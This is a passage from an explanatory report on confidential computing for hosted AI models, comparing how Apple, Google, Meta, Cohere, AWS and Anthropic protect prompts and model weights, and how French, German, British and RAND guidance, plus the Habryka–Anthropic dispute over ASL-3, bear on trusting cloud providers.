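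An attacker might still alter a server after it goes into service. Suppose the service has N servers, a phone encrypts each request for m of them, and the attacker controls one. If the load balancer picks servers at random and a user sends r requests, the chance that the attacker can decrypt at least one is no more than

1 − (1 − m/N)^r

With 10,000 servers and five per request (invented figures), the attacker could decrypt at most one request in 2,000. Someone who sent 1,000 requests would still have up to a 39% chance of exposing at least one, so the design doesn't guarantee that all of a heavy user's prompts stay private. But it does stop the attacker from choosing whose prompts to read, which makes the attack much less useful against a particular politician or company. A prompt that the attacker does read may still identify its sender, for example by including a name.

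An attacker who controls more of the system can do more:

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can get |
|---|---|
| The load balancer | Encrypted requests, and the model each one needs |
| One server | A small share of requests, without the senders' internet addresses |
| One server and the load balancer | More requests, but not a chosen person's; Apple says statistical checks on the choice of servers protect against this |
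| One server, the load balancer and the relay | Requests from a chosen internet address |
| Apple's process for approving software | Potentially every request, but the altered software leaves a permanent entry in the public log |

### The companies that guard Apple's servers

Apple runs Private Cloud Compute in its own data centres and in rented colocation space. According to an audit report from the accounting firm EY, Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC provide physical security for Apple. Apple commissioned the audit, which covers how it prepared servers for the service between May 2025 and April 2026, before the service expanded to Google's data centres.

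EY concluded that Apple's controls were effective. Members of three separate Apple teams must take part whenever Apple issues certificates, and each server must pass five checks before it receives one. Apple automates much of this work because a single issuing session can cover thousands of servers.

EY did not test the controls at the three colocation companies. Apple assumes that they approve everyone who enters, withdraw a former employee's access within 24 hours, review access every quarter and keep camera images for 90 days. Apple reads the companies' own audit reports once a year to gain some assurance of this. EY's report is therefore good evidence about how a server enters service, but weak evidence about who can reach it afterwards. Under a notice in the report, only a few groups, such as Apple's business customers, may rely on it, and ordinary iPhone users are not among them.

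### Private Cloud Compute in Google's data centres

Apple uses Google Cloud for its most demanding new features, such as complex reasoning and operating other software. Apple built the models with technology from Google's Gemini family. When Apple announced the extension, NVIDIA said the service was already using its GPUs. The comparison below draws on Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* and Google's account of the project, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla's *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (2026).

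| Part of the service | Apple's own servers | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Main processor | Apple silicon | Intel, with TDX |
| AI accelerator | Apple silicon | NVIDIA Blackwell GPU in confidential mode |
| Security chip that anchors the startup checks | Apple's Secure Enclave | Google's Titan, used together with Intel's and NVIDIA's protections |
| Host software | Apple's | Open-source software that Apple and Google developed together |
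| Approval of the software that phones trust | Apple | Apple |
| Building | Apple or a colocation company | Google |

Apple still decides what software an iPhone will trust. Google supplies the machines, the building, the Titan chips and part of the engineering.

Apple also describes several protections beyond ordinary confidential computing. The host can still spy on a standard CVM through side channels, as in TDXRay. Apple therefore counts the host's firmware and operating system as part of the TCB, and promises to publish that software and give nobody privileged access to it. This enlarges the TCB, but a host limited to inspected software would be unable to carry out such an attack.

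Apple keeps a ledger of every Google machine in the service. It can add entries but cannot change existing ones without detection. Phones could use the ledger as an allow-list. For parts that could leak user data, Apple also requires attestation from at least two independent vendors, so an attacker who stole an Intel key with the TEE.fail method might still need a matching attestation from a Titan chip.

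Other measures limit the damage from software flaws. Each request's network data first goes to a separate process, so a malformed message that exploits a bug there doesn't immediately give an attacker control of the model. Apple restarts shared inference software frequently and keeps the attested keys in another CVM that accepts no outside input.

These protections should work well against outsiders and individual Google employees, but they are weaker against Google itself because it makes the Titan chips and has physical access to the servers. Google could issue false statements from Titan and use an interposer to try to obtain Intel's keys. Apple's announcement does not mention factory imaging or sealed cases for Google's machines. Apple says the rule against targeting individual users still applies. That would limit what one altered server reveals, but Google has access to all the servers.

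Apple said it would move gradually towards the full set of protections during the summer preview, but did not give dates for individual protections. Early users may therefore have had less protection than the announcement describes. Apple also promised an updated security guide and details of a research programme for the Google Cloud version later in 2026.

### Anthropic's design for weights and prompts

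Apple presents its measures as protection for users' data. Anthropic, which relies on other companies for computing, also wants to protect its models' weights from theft. It described its approach in the paper it wrote with Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and in an accompanying post, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*.

An inference server contains a lot of software that engineers change often, and a flaw anywhere in it could expose the weights. Anthropic proposes moving the sensitive work into a small program called a loader, which runs in its own virtual machine. The loader decrypts the weights and prompts, passes them to the accelerator and encrypts the results. The rest of the inference server handles only ciphertext. It can have the loader run a program only if Anthropic's build system has signed that program, and the build system signs only code that several engineers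 have reviewed.

A key service releases the decryption keys after checking an attestation report based on the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Before each prompt reaches the loader, a separate server decrypts it, converts it into tokens and encrypts it again. Side channels in that server's tokenizer would therefore expose prompts even if the loader were secure.

Anthropic wanted hardware to encrypt the loader's memory, but said the technology for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator was not yet well established. Until it was, Anthropic would rely on its cloud providers to secure the building and the hypervisor. A malicious provider could still read the loader's memory, so the design as described would mainly protect against intruders and rogue employees in the rest of Anthropic's own systems.

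Protecting the weights also depends on who controls their decryption key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to keep it:

| Location of the key service | Main advantage | Main risk or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider's own key service | Easy to connect to confidential workloads | The provider, or an intruder with the model owner's administrator account, could change the rules and decrypt the weights |
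| Model owner's own computer | The cloud provider can't change the rules | The owner has to build the service securely, check attestation correctly and protect the connection |
| Inside the TEE that runs the model | The key never leaves the TEE | Some TEEs have no permanent storage or reliable source of secret random numbers |

They say that the top two security levels in RAND's report on model weights effectively require the third option. For especially dangerous models, they suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. The owner also has to withdraw approval from old versions of the loader, or an attacker could start one with a known flaw, let it pass attestation and take the key.

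The model owner and the cloud provider also have reason to distrust each other's software. If only one of them compiles the loader, that party could add a back door that doesn't appear in the source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that both compile the same source code and compare the resulting files. This works only if the build process produces an identical file every time.

Anthropic also suggested limiting how fast data can leave a server that holds plaintext weights. At 1 MB per second, a 400 GB model would take more than four days to copy. The limit would slow an attacker who had broken into the loader, but not someone who had stolen the weight key and could download the encrypted weights from storage. Another idea was to have the loader run the model only after a safety classifier had approved the request, which would guard against misuse as well as theft.

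Anthropic called this a sketch of early research and said it was too soon to predict which features it might offer. Apple, Google and Meta have deployed their services.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google introduced Private AI Compute in November 2025 for AI features on devices such as its Pixel phones. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), requests pass through CVMs on AMD processors to Google's TPUs. Google does not run the TPUs in a standard TEE but says its hardened platform gives them comparable protection. Like Apple, Google uses outside relays to hide users' internet addresses, and anonymous tokens to keep users' identities separate from their requests.

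Google's service differs from Apple's mainly in who checks the attestation. An iPhone compares a server's evidence with a public log, whereas Google's client software trusts a built-in public key. Google's key store will use the matching private key only for a server with a token from Borg Prime, the central system that manages Google's computing jobs. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation.

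In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) reviewed this arrangement for the security firm NCC Group. They found that it protects users well against malicious insiders, but that Google "as a whole organization" could expose data by making Borg Prime issue fraudulent tokens. They considered this unavoidable because whoever designs the chips can include a way to extract data.

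They are right about the chips, but issuing a fraudulent token is much easier than altering a chip. With its log, Apple has shown that a company can at least make it harder to substitute software in secret. Google publishes hashes of its server software, but in the first release outsiders couldn't confirm that the servers were running that software. Google plans to let experts inspect the attestation evidence. The review took 100 person-days and did not cover the AMD-based platform that the CVMs run on.

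Google originally promised to discard a user's data at the end of each session. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced in September 2026 a memory that persists between sessions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, described the feature as planned. An attacker could try to steal stored memories after a session ends, so users would also depend on how Google protects the stored data and its keys. Google separately introduced a confidential version of its TPU with AMD host processors in November 2026, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*.

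### Meta's Private Processing

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta can't read them, but a model needs the plaintext to summarise them. Meta built Private Processing to handle such tasks, and PPC Land reports that WhatsApp's Incognito Chat, a private way to talk to Meta's AI, uses it too. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026), the system runs on AMD processors with SEV-SNP and NVIDIA H100 GPUs.

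Meta has Cloudflare keep the log of approved software and Fastly run the relay that hides users' internet addresses, according to NCC Group (2025). Meta therefore can't secretly rewrite the log without Cloudflare's help. But Meta operates the servers and writes the WhatsApp software that checks them.

Meta accepts the H100's unencrypted links between GPUs for now, partly because of their speed and the lack of commercial equipment for reading them. It says it is evaluating newer hardware, such as Blackwell.

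The security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems in the system before launch, eight of them serious. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) gives two examples that left AMD's attestation looking valid:

- The CVM loaded a settings file after the hardware had measured its software. An employee could have used the file to load malicious code that copied users' messages.
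- A hypervisor could give the CVM a false list of hardware. The CVM would then let an invented device read its memory.

Meta now restricts what the settings file can contain and checks the hardware list during startup. It fixed 16 of the 28 problems completely and four partly, and decided not to fix eight minor ones. One of the fixes tied attestation reports to a random number from the client, which stopped attackers from reusing old reports but did not remove the relay flaw.

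The audit also led Meta to restrict which processors users' devices trust, because SEV-SNP doesn't fully protect against physical attacks. Meta publishes the identities of authorised machines in an external log but, like any allow-list, this doesn't protect against tampering with the listed machines. Trail of Bits also found that outsiders couldn't yet fully reproduce Meta's software images, which makes it harder to confirm that the images match the source code.

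### Cohere's encrypted Model Vault

Cohere, which develops language models for businesses, offers a service called Model Vault Encrypted. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, each customer gets dedicated servers with Intel or AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. The customer's software encrypts requests with keys generated inside the TEE, so Cohere doesn't have the keys to read them.

Customers rely on Intel Trust Authority to check the attestation evidence, so on an Intel server, Intel both makes the processor and judges whether the processor's report is valid. Cohere makes its own server software open source and reproducible, so customers can check that the running version matches the published code. But they can't inspect some of the firmware from the hardware vendor and cloud platform.

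Cohere says the cloud provider can't read prompts or answers, but this holds only if the provider doesn't tamper with the servers. Cohere lists "deep physical access" as a remaining risk, but its examples are laboratory techniques such as measuring power use and probing chips, so customers might not realise that the risk includes cheap interposers like DDRop's.

### AWS Nitro and the trusted operator

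AWS launched its Nitro System, which combines its own hardware and virtualisation software, in 2017. AWS's promise of no operator access to Nitro covers its automated systems as well as its staff, according to its *Isolate data from your own operators*. AWSInsider (2024) reports that the promise extends to data sent to GPUs and to AWS's own Trainium chips. AWS also applies it to Mantle, a newer inference system in its Bedrock AI service. In Mantle, AWS uses signed measurements to check the software that handles weights and prompts, according to AWS's description in HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*.

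These restrictions may be very effective against employees, but AWS remains inside the trusted computing base (TCB). It designs Nitro, writes the hypervisor and controls the building. It also certifies its own system, whereas a customer using SEV-SNP can check AMD's signature. AWS (2026) notes that the restrictions in its service terms are legally binding, so customers can enforce the contract if they discover a breach.

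AWS has also used mathematical proof to check the part of its hypervisor that separates virtual machines, as Saidi explains in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*. The proof is meant to rule out unauthorised flows of information between the machines. This protects well against programming errors such as the KVM flaw found in 2026, but customers still have to trust AWS to run the code it verified.

### Who is trusted in each service

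In the table, "hardware", "software" and "building" list the parties that users or model owners trust to keep data secret. "Availability" lists those that could interrupt the service.

| Service | Hardware | Software | Building | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute on its own servers (in use) | Apple | Apple, with releases in a public log | Apple, Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC | Apple, the colocation companies and the relay operator |
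| Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud (preview began in June 2026) | Intel, NVIDIA and Google | Apple, and Google for part of the host software | Google | Apple, Google and the relay operator |
| Anthropic's confidential inference design (proposed) | Makers of the processor, accelerator and TPM | Anthropic, and the cloud provider for the hypervisor | Cloud provider | Cloud provider, Anthropic and whoever runs the key service |
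| Google's Private AI Compute (in use) | AMD and Google | Google | Google | Google and the relay operators |
| Meta's Private Processing (in use) | AMD and NVIDIA | Meta, with approved software in Cloudflare's log | Meta | Meta, Cloudflare and Fastly |
| Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted (offered to customers) | Intel or AMD, and NVIDIA | Authors of the open-source software, Intel's attestation service, and suppliers of closed firmware | Cloud provider | Cloud provider, Cohere and Intel's attestation service |
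| AWS Nitro (in use) | AWS and the makers of any outside processors or GPUs | AWS, and the customer for its own software | AWS | AWS |

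## How organisations decide whether to accept the remaining trust

Governments disagree about how far customers should trust a cloud provider. France's cybersecurity agency recommends confidential computing as an extra layer of protection, but advises against relying on it if the provider may be hostile. Its certificate for cloud services excludes providers under foreign control, whereas Germany's rules for federal agencies do not. AI developers set their own standards, and in 2025 Anthropic and a critic argued publicly over whether Anthropic's standard covered theft by the companies that host its models. A customer's decision depends mostly on who might attack and how much the data or model is worth to the attacker.

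### The French agency's advice

ANSSI advises cloud customers to turn on CVMs whenever they are available, but not to rely on confidential computing if they consider the provider untrustworthy. The two recommendations address different attackers. A CVM stops an administrator who simply copies a virtual machine's memory, and it makes attacks by other tenants harder. The agency considers this a net benefit in most cases, even for a customer who never checks an attestation report. But an administrator who targets one customer can choose from many known weaknesses, so the agency considers the technology "not secure enough" against that attacker.

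ANSSI's other objections concern how customers buy and use the technology. In October 2025 no server TEE had been evaluated under Common Criteria, the international standard for assessing security products, and nobody had written a suitable set of test requirements. Customers also rarely use a CVM on its own. If it stores results in the provider's database or relies on the provider's login service, the customer is trusting the provider again. ANSSI is just as wary of "confidential services", which a provider runs in its own TEEs, because it believes that customers can never meaningfully attest them. That is too sweeping, since an iPhone checks the software on Apple's servers against a public log. The attacks published since then support the agency's main point. BreakFAST and Staleus needed only a malicious hypervisor, and DDRop needed a $159 device as well.

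The agency recommends that customers who fear their provider use either a provider they trust or dedicated servers in a controlled building. Renting a whole server from the same provider meets only the dedicated-server part of the second option, because the provider's technicians can still open the machine. The agency also encourages customers to use confidential computing on dedicated servers as an extra layer of protection.

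This advice is sound, but it only moves the trust elsewhere. A customer who picks a provider because it seems trustworthy has little technical protection if that judgement is wrong.

### SecNumCloud and foreign legal orders

A trustworthy provider may still have to obey a government that the customer does not trust. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order a company within US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the servers are in Europe. The French data protection authority, CNIL, warned in *Cloud* (2024) that hosting companies with American parents may therefore have to disclose their customers' data.

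SecNumCloud is ANSSI's certificate for cloud services. Section 19.6 of its rules, ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d’informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022), is meant to protect customers from non-European law:

- The provider must have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in the EU.
- Companies based outside the EU may not own more than 24% of the provider individually or 39% together. They may not hold a veto or appoint most of its directors.
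- A supplier that is based outside the EU, or that a company there controls, must have no technical means of obtaining customers' data. This includes technical records about customers, such as logs.
- The provider must be able to keep the service running without that supplier, using its own skills or services available from at least two other companies.
- The provider must tell customers within a month about any change that could affect these conditions.

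Two American investors could own 20% and 19% of a provider, but a third could not then buy another 1%. The provider must also store and process data in the EU, but that would not be enough alone, because the CLOUD Act applies to the company wherever its servers are.

ANSSI says that confidential computing does not by itself meet the requirements of section 19.6. If an American court orders a US-owned provider to produce the data of a French customer who uses a CVM and keeps the keys elsewhere, the provider has only ciphertext to hand over. This helps against a routine order, but the provider could still fit an interposer to its own server, so it has the technical means that section 19.6 forbids. Some governments can also demand technical help. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act, for example, lets ministers secretly order a company to maintain the ability to assist with surveillance. Encryption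 also does not change who owns the provider. ANSSI describes technical barriers as only one of three types of measures that together protect customers from foreign law.

A provider can meet the ownership rules and still use American technology. S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence company Thales, received SecNumCloud qualification on December 17, 2025. It operates a Google Cloud region autonomously, according to Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*. Its customers have to trust Thales instead of Google with the machines, and section 19.6 does not protect them from a French legal order.

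### German, British and American guidance

Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, requires cloud services for federal agencies to meet a set of criteria called C5. According to Orrick's *Data Localization and the Sovereign Cloud* (2026), providers must disclose where they process data and how they handle government requests, and they must limit access by state authorities. C5 does not require them to keep data in Germany, and it does not exclude non-European companies.

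France does not accept C5 as equivalent to SecNumCloud. In an answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the French government said that AWS or any other provider seeking the French certificate would have to pass the French assessment, including its test of protection from foreign law. An EU-wide certificate might have settled the difference, but in July 2024 CNIL complained that the draft no longer gave providers a way to demonstrate this protection.

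The German approach gives customers information and lets them decide. That works for ordinary legal requests, but a provider can't tell customers about an order it must keep secret.

British guidance is closer to the German approach. In its cloud security principles, the National Cyber Security Centre asks customers to find out where a provider holds their data and which countries' laws apply, but it sets no limit on foreign ownership. For information classified as secret, the US Defense Department requires dedicated cloud infrastructure run by American citizens with security clearance, which resembles the French advice for customers who fear a targeted attack.

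American, British and other security agencies published joint guidance for AI developers, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, in 2024. It recommends isolating stored model weights, for example in a hardware security module. This protects the weights only while they are in storage.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, defines five security levels according to the attackers a developer should be able to withstand.

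| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Resources RAND gives them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days and $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks and $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months and $1 million |
| 4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions in their standard operations | 100 people, a year and $10 million |
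| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion |

RAND recommends limiting how many copies of the model weights exist, how many people can access them and which software can read them. At security levels 4 and 5, it also recommends confidential computing that resists physical attack. At level 5, it further recommends almost completely isolating the systems that hold the weights.

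An amateur could afford DDRop's $159 device on the level 1 budget, but would lack access to the server hall and control of the hypervisor. A level 4 attacker has the time and staff to recruit people who have both. A cloud provider does not fit neatly into the table, because it already has both kinds of access and may also have a level 4 attacker's resources.

AI companies later used these levels in their own safety policies. Google DeepMind's framework recommends specific RAND levels for models with specific dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" (level 4) for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate the work of large research teams. These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to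 following them alone.

For models that automate research, Anthropic adds that developers bound by credible industry-wide safety rules would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. Google and Microsoft develop models and also host other companies' models, so if such rules bound them, a developer using either company's cloud could meet the recommended standard without protecting its weights from that company. That would make cloud hosting much easier to justify, but only if someone enforced the rules.

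### The dispute over Anthropic's security standard

Anthropic applies a security standard called ASL-3 to models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. It first used the standard for Claude Opus 4, as it explained in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that the company was probably violating it. Habryka runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared. The argument had four steps:

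1. Anthropic had promised to protect its weights from "corporate espionage teams".
2. It sends the weights to many ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
3. A senior executive at one of these companies could give such a team unlimited physical access to the servers.
4. A competent team could then extract the weights.

Habryka thought there was only about a 6% chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. Max Hodak objected that theft would be a felony and would hurt Microsoft far more than it could help. Habryka replied that executives sometimes commit serious crimes under pressure, as in Volkswagen's emissions fraud, and that Anthropic's promise did not depend on how motivated the attackers were.

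Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, responded that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every environment, including its cloud partners', and had made no exceptions. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, responded that the attack Habryka described was outside the policy's scope. He cited a May 14, 2025 change that excluded "sophisticated" insiders from the standard. Until then, according to Anthropic (2026), the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

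The policy in force at the time gives each side some support. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as one who has access, or can request temporary access, to "systems that process model weights". The definition does not mention an employer, so it could include someone at a cloud provider. But it appears in a footnote to the words "internal employees". Anthropic also required itself to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment. It justified the May change by referring to the "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal a model. Few readers would expect these passages to cover a Google executive.

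Anthropic's stated purpose for ASL-3 is a better argument for leaving cloud providers out. It designed ASL-3 mainly around the danger that many people might get access to a model without safeguards and use it to make weapons. A cloud company that stole the weights to improve its own products would not add much to that danger. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic had not clearly left cloud providers out. Karnofsky later wrote that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights, and did not know why the policy was worded differently.

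Habryka was therefore probably right about the wording but did not establish a breach. Anthropic promised to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts", and judging whether it kept that promise would require details of its arrangements with cloud companies, which Clinton would not discuss. The technical argument is plausible, given what researchers have done with cheap interposers. One commenter replied that NCC Group had confirmed AWS's promise of no operator access to Nitro, but that promise doesn't rule out tampering with the hardware.

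Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the version that took effect on July 8 no longer lists the attackers in scope. Anthropic now promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For the models at issue in the dispute, it recommends precautions against "opportunistic theft", with a focus on individuals and relatively small teams. An operation backed by a cloud company's executives doesn't fit that description, so Habryka's charge would be much harder to make today. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company also turned some earlier commitments into recommendations for the industry.

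Habryka had suggested an explicit exception for major compute providers or, failing that, a clear definition of "insider". The July version has neither. A reader still can't tell from the policy how far Anthropic tries to protect its weights from the companies that host them.

### A hospital sending patient notes to a hosted model

Suppose a French hospital wants to use a hosted language model to summarise patient notes. The most likely attackers are a curious employee at the cloud provider or the model company, and a criminal who breaks into either one. A foreign government is a less likely attacker, but it might order the provider to hand over a particular patient's records.

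Confidential computing would stop the provider's administrators from reading the hospital's notes directly from memory, but the model company could still log them unless the hospital's software checks the attestation and someone independent has examined the approved code. A skilled administrator might also try to reconstruct the notes by watching the tokenizer, as in TDXRay, so the hospital should ask how the service prevents that.

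The contract has to cover the remaining risks. It should forbid the model company to keep the notes or train on them, and require both companies to report breaches. ANSSI's rules for certified providers contain other useful terms. The provider must erase the customer's data when the contract ends, after 21 days' notice. It must also let the customer leave without penalty if the provider loses its certificate, and return the data in a form the customer can use elsewhere.

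French law requires a separate certificate, HDS, for companies that host health data. According to Mondaq, SecNumCloud goes further and suits data whose breach could endanger someone's health or life. A German hospital would have to follow section 393 of the country's health insurance code, which Chambers and Partners' *Cloud Computing 2025* (2025) describes as setting detailed requirements.

The French hospital should choose a model service on a SecNumCloud-certified cloud that also meets the health-hosting rules, with confidential mode switched on. It should remove names and dates of birth from the notes when the task doesn't need them. Staff need a way to work when the service is down.

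If no certified cloud offers a suitable model, the hospital could run an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on its own server. It should do this in any case for the records of patients a foreign government might be looking for, such as exiled dissidents. Confidential computing on a US-owned cloud would make those records harder to obtain, but the provider could still be ordered to help.

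### A start-up hosting weights at a small GPU provider

A hypothetical start-up would lose $5 million if a competitor obtained its model. It needs one server with eight GPUs, and a small provider offers the lowest price. The main danger is the provider's staff. At a small company, one engineer may have both administrator rights and access to the server hall, and could carry out an attack like DDRop without an accomplice. A competitor could bribe that engineer or buy the whole provider.

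Confidential computing would stop the engineer, or an intruder who took over the hypervisor remotely, from copying the weights through the hypervisor, as long as the firmware was up to date. The start-up can improve on this by renting the whole server, installing its own hypervisor and attesting every stage of the boot process. It should refuse AMD's Milan chips, because an administrator can extract their attestation secret remotely. None of these measures prevents the engineer from physically opening the server.

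The contract should name the machine and the building, and forbid the provider from moving the server or handing it to a subcontractor. It should also require notice before anyone opens the case, so that the start-up can withhold the weight key until someone it trusts has looked inside. ANSSI's one-month rule for reporting changes is a useful model for changes of ownership, although the start-up would want notice before a sale. Compensation is less useful, because a provider with $1 million in assets can't pay for a $5 million loss.

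The start-up can compare the remaining risk with the price. Suppose the small provider charges $2 less per GPU-hour than a large one (all the prices and losses here are invented). The yearly saving is

8 GPUs × 8,760 hours × $2 = $140,160

The small provider is worth using only if it adds less than $140,160 to the expected yearly loss from theft. With $5 million at stake, that means raising the yearly chance of theft by less than 2.8 percentage points. The limit would be 28 points for a light adaptation of a free model, if theft would cost only $500,000, and 0.14 points for a $100 million model.

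Nobody can estimate the chance of theft that precisely, but the start-up can still use the limits. It should take the cheaper offer for the $500,000 model. For the $5 million model, it should pay for the larger provider unless the small one can show, preferably through an independent audit covering several months, that nobody has both administrator rights and unsupervised access to the server. It should not use the small provider for the $100 million model at all. The same applies to any model that might reproduce private training data, whatever the model's value, because the calculation leaves out the harm to the people in that data.

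### A frontier developer facing a state attacker

The hardest case is an attacker at RAND's level 4 or 5 targeting a developer with one of the most capable models. An intelligence agency could break in remotely, recruit a technician and an administrator, or intercept servers before delivery. It could also order a cloud provider within its jurisdiction to cooperate, and it might coerce a chip maker.

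Confidential computing would make the remote attack harder, because the intruder would need a flaw in the isolation as well as control of the hypervisor. But researchers keep finding such flaws, and an agency with hundreds of specialists may well know of others.

A contract that promises compensation is almost worthless here, because the developer can't get stolen weights back and the provider may have to obey a secret order. The developer needs contracts that give it control of the site, including a dedicated building with its own guards and cameras, and that let its staff inspect every server on arrival and attend every repair. It should also adopt the offline key service and the limit on outgoing data that Anthropic has suggested. The building and its owner should be outside the attacker's jurisdiction.

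These measures are too expensive to repeat in every cloud region. Habryka points out that Claude is available in many regions of Amazon's and Google's clouds, which suggests that the weights are in many data centres. A developer that takes a state attacker seriously would serve its most capable model from a few sites it controls, and let cloud partners host models whose theft would do less harm. Customers elsewhere could still send requests to those sites, with somewhat longer delays, but the developer would lose those that must keep their data in their own country.

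If theft of a model could contribute to a catastrophe, its developer should keep the weights only on servers it can guard and inspect itself. No confidential server on sale can replace that control. Guarding the building that houses the servers also makes the developer less dependent on attestation, because its own staff know which machines are there and who has opened them.

Even this would probably not reach level 5. The developer would still depend on its chip makers and its own employees, and RAND expected that companies would need help from national security agencies to withstand the most capable states. A developer that accepts such help has to trust its own government with knowledge of its defences.
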